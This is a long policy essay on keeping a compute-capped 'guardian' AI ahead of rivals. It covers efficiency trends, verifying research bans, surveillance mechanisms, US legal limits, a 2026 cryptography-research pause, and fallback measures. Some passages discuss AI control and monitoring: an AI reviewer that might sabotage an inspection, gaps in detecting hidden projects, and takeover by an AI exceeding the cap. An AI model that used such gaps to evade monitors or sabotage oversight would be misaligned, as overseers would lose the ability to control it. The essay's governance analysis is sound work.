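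Some supporters of restraint still prefer to limit only compute and let algorithmic research continue, because chips are physical objects that governments can count. *Additional research for Plan A* calls this version of the plan more enforceable than the original. A commenter on *AI 2040* guessed that heavy limits of this kind could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. For a cap to last that long against the lone group, g would have to be between 1.8 (for 15 years) and 1.3 (for 30 years). Even the slowest rates measured in small training runs, 1.6 to 1.9, overlap only partly with that range.

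For a capped guardian, the best starting point is probably to restrict general-capability research and keep methods that make training cheaper secret. This would target the discoveries that help a hidden project most, while leaving applied research and some supervised safety work legal. Restricting only large experiments would miss too many of those discoveries, and banning all algorithmic research would be hard to justify unless the narrower rule had failed.

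### When the guardian must restrict research

Overseers can rearrange the lifetime formula to find the fastest progress that a cap could survive. The time they need includes the time the guardian takes to find and stop a project. These are the highest values of g at which a 10²⁷ FLOP guardian stays ahead long enough, if rivals get no new chips and the guardian fails once a rival matches it.

| Time needed | Lone group | Well-funded group |
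|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71 | 7.1 |
| 5 years | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50 years | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A guardian that only has to stay ahead of lone groups for two years need not restrict research, since its cap would be high enough even if g were 60. The same is true for about five years if progress is as slow as Carlsmith assumes. It might be true for ten years or more if small projects gain as little from new methods as the experiments on small training runs suggest, but the overseers would have to be confident that no rival had a stronger model to copy. They could also avoid restricting research if they had a safe way to raise the cap or replace the guardian before its lead ran out.

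A g of 10 is already too fast for a two-year cap against a well-funded group with hidden chips. If the overseers cannot find those chips, they have to restrict algorithmic research, probably from the day they set the cap. They also have to restrict it if the guardian must last for decades, for example because people want to enhance human intelligence before attempting a more capable AI. With λ = 0.5, keeping the well-funded group behind for 20 years would mean cutting research to less than 1% of its former level, which is beyond even the optimistic end of Scher's guess.

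Restricting algorithmic research would not keep a capped guardian ahead of a state with 100,000 hidden chips or a thief with a copy of the guardian's weights, because neither needs better algorithms to match it. A research ban would have drawbacks without reducing either threat.

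## Carrying out and checking a restriction on research

A restriction on general-capability research helps a capped guardian only if someone can tell when people break it. The biggest difficulty is that much algorithmic research needs very little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that fewer than eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

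### What an algorithmic experiment needs

The developers of both models had described their training in detail. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in these models or in the three earlier ones they were developed from. For each one, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train every model in that paper, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. These are some of the results, with the chips converted to H100-equivalents.

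| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the experiments | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up the transformer's central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
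| ZeRO | Spreads a model's memory across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 could repeat those experiments in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, took a negligible number of operations. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a short test can show that they work, though the test may need many chips at once.

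Capping total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, roughly 10²¹ FLOP, would also have blocked only about half of the innovations. The lone group with 16 H100s could do that many operations about 200 times a year.

Research takes more compute than these figures indicate, because papers seldom report failed experiments. If a group had to try ten ideas at 10²¹ FLOP each for every one that worked, the 16 chips could still produce 20 successes a year, provided that its members had enough good ideas and used the chips for nothing else. The study also leaves out the later experiments that confirmed each method at scale, the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, and everything after pre-training.

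However, the researchers had plenty of compute and could probably have managed with less. Barnett suggests that strict limits might push people towards ideas that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small training runs, the kind a hidden project would want. DeepSeek's work under American export controls may be an example. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a comparable Llama model took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and its chief executive has said that the chip bans did hurt the company. DeepSeek also had far more chips than a lone group would.

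The compute used in experiments for each new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments, or five years of the lone group's computing. But the trend is based on the compute researchers used, and some may have run larger experiments only because they had larger computers.

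Scher cites Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer as reporting that many ideas that work in small experiments give disappointing results in large ones. A project trying to go far beyond the guardian would therefore need big clusters to test its ideas, which are easier to watch, but one trying only to match the guardian cheaply might not need them.

### How many people to watch

New ideas come from people, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, which gives a rough idea of how many the authorities would have to consider if they included a wider group.

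Keeping track of a few thousand people requires no new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools needed for a halt by how ready they are, and gives its highest grade to tracking key researchers. AI researchers who lost their jobs to a ban might also need help like that given to Soviet nuclear scientists. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep those scientists in peaceful, paid work, so that fewer of them would sell their skills to weapons programmes.

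It would also matter whether researchers thought the restriction was justified. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some of the most dangerous ones. That precedent is encouraging, but the biologists gave up only certain experiments, while many AI researchers would have to give up their main line of work.

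The number of experts will not stay small without intervention, because universities train more every year and better AI tools let less skilled people do more. A 2026 estimate could be badly out of date halfway through a ten-year cap.

### The 28 mechanisms

Scher surveys 28 ways to verify that people are obeying a ban on AI research, or to make violations less likely. They fall into four groups, which deal with hidden projects, known organisations, the use of known chips, and the spread of dangerous knowledge and models.

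Eight mechanisms address hidden projects. Scher's first choice is to protect and reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, governments might also offer asylum to informants and their families.

Inspectors could interview researchers and officials too, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do at chemical facilities. The same convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which the other state cannot refuse. No state has used that power, so nobody knows how well it would work. Scher also includes lie-detector tests. The CIA and the NSA, America's code-breaking agency, require their staff to take them, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable,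 so a suspicious result could at most justify investigating further.

The largest group, with 12 mechanisms, covers organisations the authorities already know about, such as today's AI companies. Inspectors could work there full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only whether they contain banned research, which would protect trade secrets. Employees from different departments could sign regular statements that they knew of no violation. American company bosses already have to vouch similarly for their financial reports and face criminal penalties if they lie.

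Authorities could also test an organisation's models. If compute and algorithms are supposed to stay fixed, a sudden improvement in capabilities is a sign that one of the two has changed. Scher warns that nobody can yet predict capabilities well enough for such a test to prove a violation.

Five mechanisms monitor what known chips are doing. The most valuable is probably reviewing the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A group could invent a method on a small secret cluster, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, where reviewers could see that the method was new. Another mechanism classifies each chip's activity from signs such as power draw and memory use. Cloud companies already offer similar tools for detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. None of the five mechanisms covers chips that the authorities have not found.

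The remaining three are meant to keep dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. Governments could stop developers from building AI that can do AI research, stop such AI from reaching other people, and make companies guard their algorithms and training data. The nearest precedent for software is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen countries, which added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013. Scher expects tighter secrecy to delay illegal projects at first, but doesn't expect it to provide ongoing evidence that they have made no progress.

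Scher considers three kinds of violator, and the descriptions of the mechanisms suggest which would suit each of them.

| Violator | Most suitable mechanisms | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Secret state programme | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international inspections | Staff, finances, communications, suspected sites |
| Known laboratory | Resident auditors, automated code review, review of training runs | Code, logs, research plans, chip use |
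| Isolated researcher | Monitoring of published research, interviews, stings | Papers, public code, chip rentals, offers of illegal work |

A known laboratory is the easiest to check, because the authorities can make access a condition of staying in business. A secret state programme is much harder to check. Scher considers data centres that the authorities don't know about the most difficult problem, and only a state is likely to have large ones. An isolated researcher may leave little trace, but would probably make slow progress without colleagues or chips, unless the work led to a new kind of AI. Some of these researchers might also publish their results, for instance because they opposed the ban on principle.

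Several of the best mechanisms could start quickly. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to whistleblower programmes or espionage. They give in-house auditors and surveillance of research a middle grade because both would take significant effort to put into practice. In July 2025 they gave automated auditors the lowest grade, meaning that nobody had a working prototype. That grade already looks dated, since by June 2026 Scher could point to commercial AI products that review code for bugs and security flaws. However, their makers did not design them to recognise banned research, which is a different task.

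### When AI systems do the research

The most promising checks on hidden projects depend on people, because any researcher a secret programme recruits might talk to an inspector, a journalist or a foreign spy. If AI systems did the research, the programme would need few human experts, and whistleblowers and interviews would lose much of their value. The programme would still need chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments, so the authorities would depend more on finding every cluster of chips.

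Monitoring would become easier in one respect, because authorities could record everything an AI system reads and writes on a known cluster. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to this than to watching people. AI companies already run classifiers on their services to detect forbidden uses, such as help with biological weapons, and could add AI research to the list. The harder task would be proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covered everything.

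Developers could also train their models to refuse to speed up AI research. Barnett and colleagues give their highest grade to a rule against this in a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. The grade means that a developer could easily write the rule. It doesn't cover whether a model would always follow it, and Scher says that training models to refuse still has serious reliability problems.

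A stricter option is to make sure such models never exist. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. However, nobody can yet establish the most a model can do, so a low score would not prove that it was safe.

A guardian would be an awkward exception to any such rule, because the overseers would have to keep a system with the skill they were trying to suppress. To recognise banned research, the guardian would need to understand AI research well, and an AI with that understanding could probably also do the research.

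### What a guardian could add

No study has examined how a guardian would enforce a research ban, but the survey of mechanisms gives some idea of how it might. Human inspectors can read only samples of a company's work. The American nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, but an AI company's staff may write more code in a day than two people could review in months. A guardian could assign a copy of itself to each laboratory to read all the code, experiment logs and internal messages as they appeared. It could also compare work from different places and notice when several harmless-looking projects added up to a forbidden one.

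Outside the laboratories, the guardian AI could read every new paper and public code repository. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, but it relies on a limited number of analysts.

Predicting where a piece of research will lead is difficult even for experts, and the cap makes it harder for the guardian each year, because the guardian might not see the importance of an idea beyond its understanding. Scher and colleagues suggest allowing medium-sized training runs to use only methods from an approved list, which is simpler to check. The guardian would not have to understand a new method, only notice that it was missing from the list. This would suit a capped guardian well, but developers of harmless products would have to wait for approval of every improvement.

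Automation could protect privacy better than human inspection does. A guardian might read a company's files and tell the overseers only that it had found no violation. But if it reported a violation, the accused would need a way to challenge the finding, and people might have to read the private files themselves to check the guardian's reasoning. Scher adds that inspectors would have to confirm that an AI reviewer had looked at everything and was not sabotaging the process.

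How much the guardian intrudes on privacy depends mostly on how many people it watches. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of violators and wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It would accuse about 20 innocent people if it watched 20,000 frontier researchers, and about 10,000 if it watched the 10 million or so people with some technical knowledge of AI. Even if 1,000 of those 10 million were violators, more than nine in ten of the accused would be innocent. These error rates are invented, but any realistic rates would create the same problem, which is a strong reason to limit close surveillance to the small group that can advance the frontier.

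Broad surveillance would also make political abuse easier, since anyone who could read every researcher's messages could find dissidents as well as AI projects. The guardian's files would become the world's best collection of forbidden methods, and a thief who copied them would gain years of other people's work.

### Legal limits in the United States

Most of the largest AI companies are American, so American law would affect any restriction from the start. The nearest legal model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" rule, information about how to make atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government files. It stays secret until the government decides that publication would do no harm. People who disclose it without permission can go to prison.

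Whether the rule is constitutional remains unsettled. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Others then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court.

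A born-secret rule for AI would need a new law, and courts might view it less favourably than the nuclear rule. Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government project and has few uses in ordinary life. AI methods are already common knowledge in companies and universities, and the same method can improve a weapon or a translation program. Scher and colleagues note that the government would also need an agency to make daily decisions about what the rule covers, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets.

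A ban on carrying out certain experiments would probably be easier to defend than a ban on describing them, because it restricts conduct more than speech. But a guardian that checked compliance by reading researchers' private files without a warrant could be challenged under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. A company that had agreed to inspections in return for a licence would have less reason to object.

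The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is another possible tool. It lets government agencies place a secrecy order on a patent application that affects national security, which may bar the inventor from publishing or even using the invention. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the law covers only inventions that someone tries to patent, and AI researchers often publish a method or keep it as a trade secret instead.

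Under export rules, an American company needs a licence before it shares controlled technologies with a foreigner, even one who works in the same office. Until 1996 the government also classified many cryptographic techniques as military goods, which limited how private companies could use them. Export rules could slow the spread of AI methods abroad, but they would not stop American citizens from developing new ones at home.

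### The pause in cryptography research

Cryptography also provided the most recent test of whether a government can hold back AI research. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the government, which published a warning on 2 December.

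Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and the agency would see important findings first. The story relies on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

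If the report is right, a government persuaded three competing companies to stop a valuable line of research within a few months, without a new law. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict algorithmic research. But the NSA was dealing with a few well-known companies, at least two of which had reported the discoveries themselves, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions. The pause did not test whether officials could stop an unwilling company or find a hidden project.

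Compliance has also been difficult to confirm. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI do not announce a pause. They say that they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used codes. An outsider cannot tell from this whether a company has stopped the research or is continuing it in secret. The difference would matter to a guardian's overseers, because methods developed in secret can still leak or be stolen.

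The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, objected to slowing the research at all. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when people need time to repair a weakness, but not holding back discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give everyone less reason to trust codes. Goldwasser adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has some commercial interest in the argument.

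The case supports the last point. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so secrecy at either one would not have kept the other from finding them. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign companies to do the work that Americans are not allowed to do. One of the anonymous sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

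This objection is stronger against a national rule than against a guardian with worldwide authority, which could restrict Chinese and American companies alike. Any project that the guardian had failed to find could still make the discovery independently. The guardian would also have to be careful about what it announced, because other researchers would learn from a public ban on a training method that the method is promising, just as they learn from a public warning that a code is weak that there is something to look for.

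The case for open research is weaker for AI algorithms than for encryption. When researchers find a flaw in an encryption method, its users can switch to another, so the discovery eventually makes them safer. A cheaper way to train AI mainly helps a capped guardian's rivals.

But secrecy about codes is much easier to maintain, because codes can be replaced and the secrecy is needed only until the replacement is finished. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to newer codes by mid-2027. A cheaper training method, however, would stay useful to a hidden project for as long as the cap remained in place, so the guardian might have to keep it secret for decades.

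## Keeping a cap adequate without a research ban

If governments reject or cannot agree on a research ban, the compute needed to match the guardian keeps falling at the full rate. The overseers can respond by shrinking the computers that rivals may keep, raising the guardian's capability level, running more copies of it, ending the cap early, or preparing society for its failure. The examples below again assume a guardian that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a lone group with 16 H100s, and a well-funded group with 1,600.

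### Tightening the hardware limit

Suppose g is 10 and the overseers cut the size of the largest uninspected cluster tenfold every year. The lone group then loses computing power as fast as it gains efficiency, and it stays 3.7 years from the guardian's level for as long as the cuts continue. A limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall like this:

| Time since the cap | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
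|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.3 chips | 1.6 chips | 0.27 chips |
| 2 years | 1.8 chips | 0.16 chips | 0.004 chips |
| 3 years | 0.6 chips | 0.016 chips | 0.00007 chips |

A top gaming card has about a sixth of an H100's capacity, so if g is 10, inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers after two years. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Tracking large stocks would work at first, but because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to scrutinize anyone with a big enough plot of land.

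Halving the limit once, to eight H100s, as Scher and colleagues think might become necessary, would delay a lone group by less than four months at a g of 10. The procedures in their draft treaty may also be too slow. Countries get 120 days to move their larger clusters into monitored sites, and by then the limit should already have fallen from 16 chips to seven or eight. The head of the treaty's technical body can lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A guardian's overseers might prefer a limit that falls automatically unless they vote to keep it.

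Barnett suggests less intrusive measures. Governments could discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent chips in large data centres instead, and could require new chips to report their location. They could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train a large model across many of them. But Scher and colleagues think on-chip controls that could withstand tampering by a state are two to five years away. If g is 10, the permitted cluster would by then be no more powerful than a gaming card.

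A lower limit also would not affect chips the authorities cannot find. The well-funded group already has a hundred times the permitted number, so a stricter rule would not slow it down.

### Raising the cap in steps

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a performance ceiling lets smaller developers catch up, and a cap creates that kind of ceiling. The overseers could raise it from time to time by training a new guardian with the latest methods. If the rival's hardware stays the same, each new guardian can use as much compute as the last, because better methods help both sides. But the guardian's capability has to rise as much as it would have if its training compute had grown g-fold every year with the original methods.

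With yearly steps and a g of 10, the lone group's shortfall drops from a factor of 5,000 to 500 before each step restores it, so the group is always 2.7 to 3.7 years from catching up. If the overseers wait two years, the shortfall drops to 50, leaving 1.7 years, and the next step has to be equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about nine months, so yearly steps would require almost continuous training.

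The overseers could also raise the cap more slowly than rivals advance, which would delay the failure without preventing it. Let r be the yearly increase in the cap, measured as the equivalent growth in training compute with the original methods. The lifetime is then

T = ln(C/K) / (ln g + ln h − ln r)

For the lone group, with no new chips, this gives:

| Yearly rise in the cap | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
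|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 3-fold | Never overtaken | 7.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 10-fold | Never overtaken | Never overtaken | 4.8 years |

These steps partly defeat the cap's purpose. Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. If that held, a guardian whose cap rose tenfold a year could handle tasks 30,000 times as long after a decade, and one whose cap rose threefold a year could handle tasks about 140 times as long. People would then have to control a system far more capable than the one they had judged safe.

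Raising the cap in steps is still safer than letting the guardian improve itself continuously, because the overseers can study each version before they authorise the next. The overseers' main difficulty would be choosing the size of each step, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. The draft treaty lets inspectors ask for copies of a partly trained model and pause the training run if the model's abilities look worrying. The overseers could test a new guardian in the same way and stop training when it reached the new cap, provided their tests revealed everything it could do.

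The pressure to skip those tests would be greatest when a rival was close. Each step would also produce weights that would be more dangerous if stolen.

### Running more copies of the guardian

The overseers could keep the guardian's capability fixed and use efficiency gains to run more copies of it. Tadepalli relies mainly on an estimate that the efficiency of running AI models rises about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the same chips could run about 75 times as many copies after 3.7 years, when the lone group reaches the guardian's level at a g of 10.

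More copies would help with searching. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of spotting a hidden project, 100 copies would find it 63% of the time and 300 copies would find it 95% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 30% of projects used a method of hiding that the guardian could not understand, it would find at most 70% of all projects, however many copies it ran.

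Tadepalli points out that standard models of economic growth imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and assumes that some tasks are beyond a weaker AI, however many copies work on them. With Tadepalli's central estimates, if AI can do only half of the necessary tasks and people do the rest, unlimited copies raise total output about sixfold. A guardian that needed people for half of its work might face a similar limit.

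The number of clusters to watch could also grow faster than the number of copies. Small computers certainly outnumber large ones, so suppose, as a made-up example, that for every cluster of a given size there are ten clusters a tenth as large. At a g of 10, the number of clusters that could train a dangerous AI would rise about tenfold a year, while the number of copies would rise 3.2-fold. After two years, each copy would have about ten times as many clusters to watch.

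The overseers could let each copy of the guardian reason for longer instead of running more copies. This would help with difficult problems, but it would also make the guardian more capable without further training. A cap on training compute alone would therefore let the guardian's abilities rise as inference became cheaper. To keep them fixed, the overseers would have to base the cap on measured performance and also limit how much computation a copy could spend on one task.

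### Setting an end date

A temporary cap should end before its calculated lifetime does, with enough time left to find and stop a project already under way. If that takes six months, the latest end dates would be:

| Rival | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone group | 3.2 years | 19 months |
| Well-funded group | 14 months | 5 months |

A cap that lasts for such a short time depends less on extrapolation than one meant to last for decades, since researchers have measured efficiency trends over periods of one to three years. Its short duration also limits how long people have to live under the guardian's surveillance.

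The date could arrive before the world is ready. Scher and colleagues say that a halt of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might be too short. They suggest conditions for lifting restrictions that nobody can schedule, including a field of safety research that has been solving problems for years, expert consensus that its methods work, and an internationally monitored project to build more advanced AI. They accept that the agreement they propose might not last as long as necessary, and that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

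Ending the cap abruptly would also be dangerous. If g stayed at 10 for three years while the guardian held everyone below its level, unused efficiency gains would compound to a factor of 1,000. A company that could afford 10²⁷ FLOP could then immediately train a model that would have taken 10³⁰ FLOP when the cap began. The gains might be smaller if the guardian had stopped the large experiments that reveal what works at scale. Even so, letting supervised developers advance in stages would be safer than lifting every limit at once.

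Politicians might also extend the cap without checking whether it was still adequate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. That may have been sensible because bombs still need uranium or plutonium, but a capped guardian's lead would be smaller at each renewal. Politicians could agree in advance that no extension is valid without either a higher cap or a new estimate of how much longer the guardian can stay ahead.

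### Relying on society's defences

Toner doubts that anyone can keep a fixed capability out of reach for long, and would use the delay to prepare. Her term "adaptation buffer" means the time between when people foresee that bad actors will soon be able to do something with AI and when those actors can do it. The cap's lifetime is a rough estimate of this buffer for anything the guardian can do. The overseers can test the guardian to learn what rivals may be able to do in a few years, though a specialised model might get there much earlier.

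Toner suggests some measures governments could take in the meantime, though she stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Against cyberattacks, they could help the operators of power grids and other essential services improve their security, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best available AI, and plan for recovery. Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses.

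To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay the release of dangerous capabilities and that researchers forecast them earlier, for example by testing how much an AI helps novices with steps towards a biological weapon. A forecast made six months sooner adds six months to the buffer whatever the value of g. Gaining the same six months by limiting a rival's computing power would require cutting it threefold if g is 10, and nearly eightfold if g is 60.

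Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, two of them argue that restricting access to AI is brittle because it depends on a single point of control, and one breakthrough in cheaper training could undo it. They favour resilience because it spreads the defences across society.

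The essay's best example is software that finds security flaws. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The essay admits that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major websites. It also explains that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies, companies and local services to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order.

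The criticism also applies to a guardian, because a guardian is a single point of control. The essay estimates that restrictions on access gain only a few months, partly because companies publish capable models. A guardian that stopped companies from publishing them might gain years, but governments that trusted it to prevent every attack might feel even less need to prepare.

The main objection is that some attacks take far fewer resources than the defence against them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that attackers have a large advantage in biology and against essential infrastructure. An engineered virus can spread faster than researchers can develop a treatment. Power and water systems may run for years or decades with known flaws because they cannot be shut down for repairs or the software's maker has gone out of business. If a country has 1,000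 such systems and each has a 99.9% chance of being secure, there is a 63% chance that an attacker could break into at least one.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as a web browser, is easier to defend. Resilience is therefore most promising where defenders can repair systems quickly, and least promising against a disease that spreads by itself. Successful preparation raises m, the point of failure in the lifetime formula, but even a tenfold rise adds only a year at a g of 10 and about seven months at a g of 60. Preparation also has benefits beyond delay. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm once a capability has spread, and stockpiles and recovery plans would still save lives after the guardian failed.

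Preparation would help much less against an AI that surpassed the guardian and acted against people on its own. Toner says her argument covers misuse by people, not AI takeover, and that she is pessimistic even about misuse if several new threats arrive within a few years. Society could prepare for abilities it had seen in the guardian, but it would have no similar warning of abilities above the cap.

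### Noticing that a cap is failing

All these responses depend on knowing how much of the lead remains. The overseers can estimate g by tracking the least training compute any model has used to reach a reference capability, as Scher did. This reference has to be below the guardian's own level, since the guardian would stop others from reaching that level. Tracking several levels would be better, with private tests that developers cannot prepare for and a record of each model's inference compute as well as its training compute.

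Suppose the least compute needed for one reference level falls fivefold in six months, a g of 25. Designers who had assumed a g of 10 would have expected the lone group to be 2.7 years away at the end of the first year. If g had been 25 all year, the group would have a shortfall of 200 instead of 500 and be only 1.6 years away. One unusually efficient model can cause a false alarm, so a sudden fall at a single level should be investigated before anyone changes the estimate.

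An unexplained improvement in a known developer's models is another warning sign, since it could come from a better method, hidden chips or a copy of a stronger model. The overseers could also look for cyberattacks too sophisticated for any known model, or for a company that sells more AI services than its chips should allow. Barnett recommends that governments track progress abroad and require developers to report new capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. But he warns that standard tests often miss important abilities, so a model's score is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

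The time between reviews should depend on how quickly the cap could fail. One reasonable rule is to take the remaining lifetime at a high value of g, subtract the time needed to respond, and divide by two, so that the overseers have two chances to notice a problem. With a g of 60 and a response time of six months, this gives:

| Rival | Lifetime at g = 60 | Time left after the response | Review interval |
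|---|---|---|---|
| Lone group | 2.1 years | 19 months | 9 months |
| Well-funded group | 1.0 year | 5 months | 3 months |
| State programme with 10,000 H100s | 0.5 years | None | Already too late |

The interval between reviews should shrink with the lead. A yearly review might be adequate when lone groups are the only concern and g is close to 10, but if g is 60, a well-funded group could catch up with the guardian between reviews. The draft treaty requires countries to update their lists of large clusters every 90 days, and reviewing the cap that often would be sensible when a well-funded group is the concern. In 90 days, the compute needed would fall 1.8-fold at a g of 10 and 2.7-fold at a g of 60.

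### What the data would miss

The least compute known to have produced a capability is only an upper limit on what that capability requires, because a hidden project may have reached it with much less and published nothing. A project with a private method ten times as efficient as the best public one would get there a year earlier than the public trend suggests if g is 10, or about two years earlier if g is 3. The overseers should therefore add a margin for secret methods, although nobody knows how large it should be.

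A research ban, if governments adopted one later, would make the trend even harder to see. Companies would publish fewer models and methods, so a flat trend might mean progress had stopped or only that it had become secret. Scher and colleagues suggest filling part of the gap by testing models from the medium-sized training runs their treaty would still allow. This would reveal some progress, but these runs may use only approved methods, so their efficiency could stay almost constant while a hidden project found much better methods.

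The overseers could measure this more directly by giving a supervised team 16 chips, the same number a lone group would have, and asking it to reach a reference capability with as little compute as possible. The team's results would show what a small group could do with current knowledge. But the team would also invent the methods the overseers most wanted to keep from rivals, and it might miss an idea someone else had found.

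Even good measurements might not show when to act. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many chips can spread before control becomes impossible, or how to measure whether a model could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development by itself. Governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it, so he recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signs. A capped guardian's overseers could, for example, commit in advance to raising the cap, restricting research or ending the arrangement once the remaining lifetime at a g of 60 is less than their response time plus one review interval.
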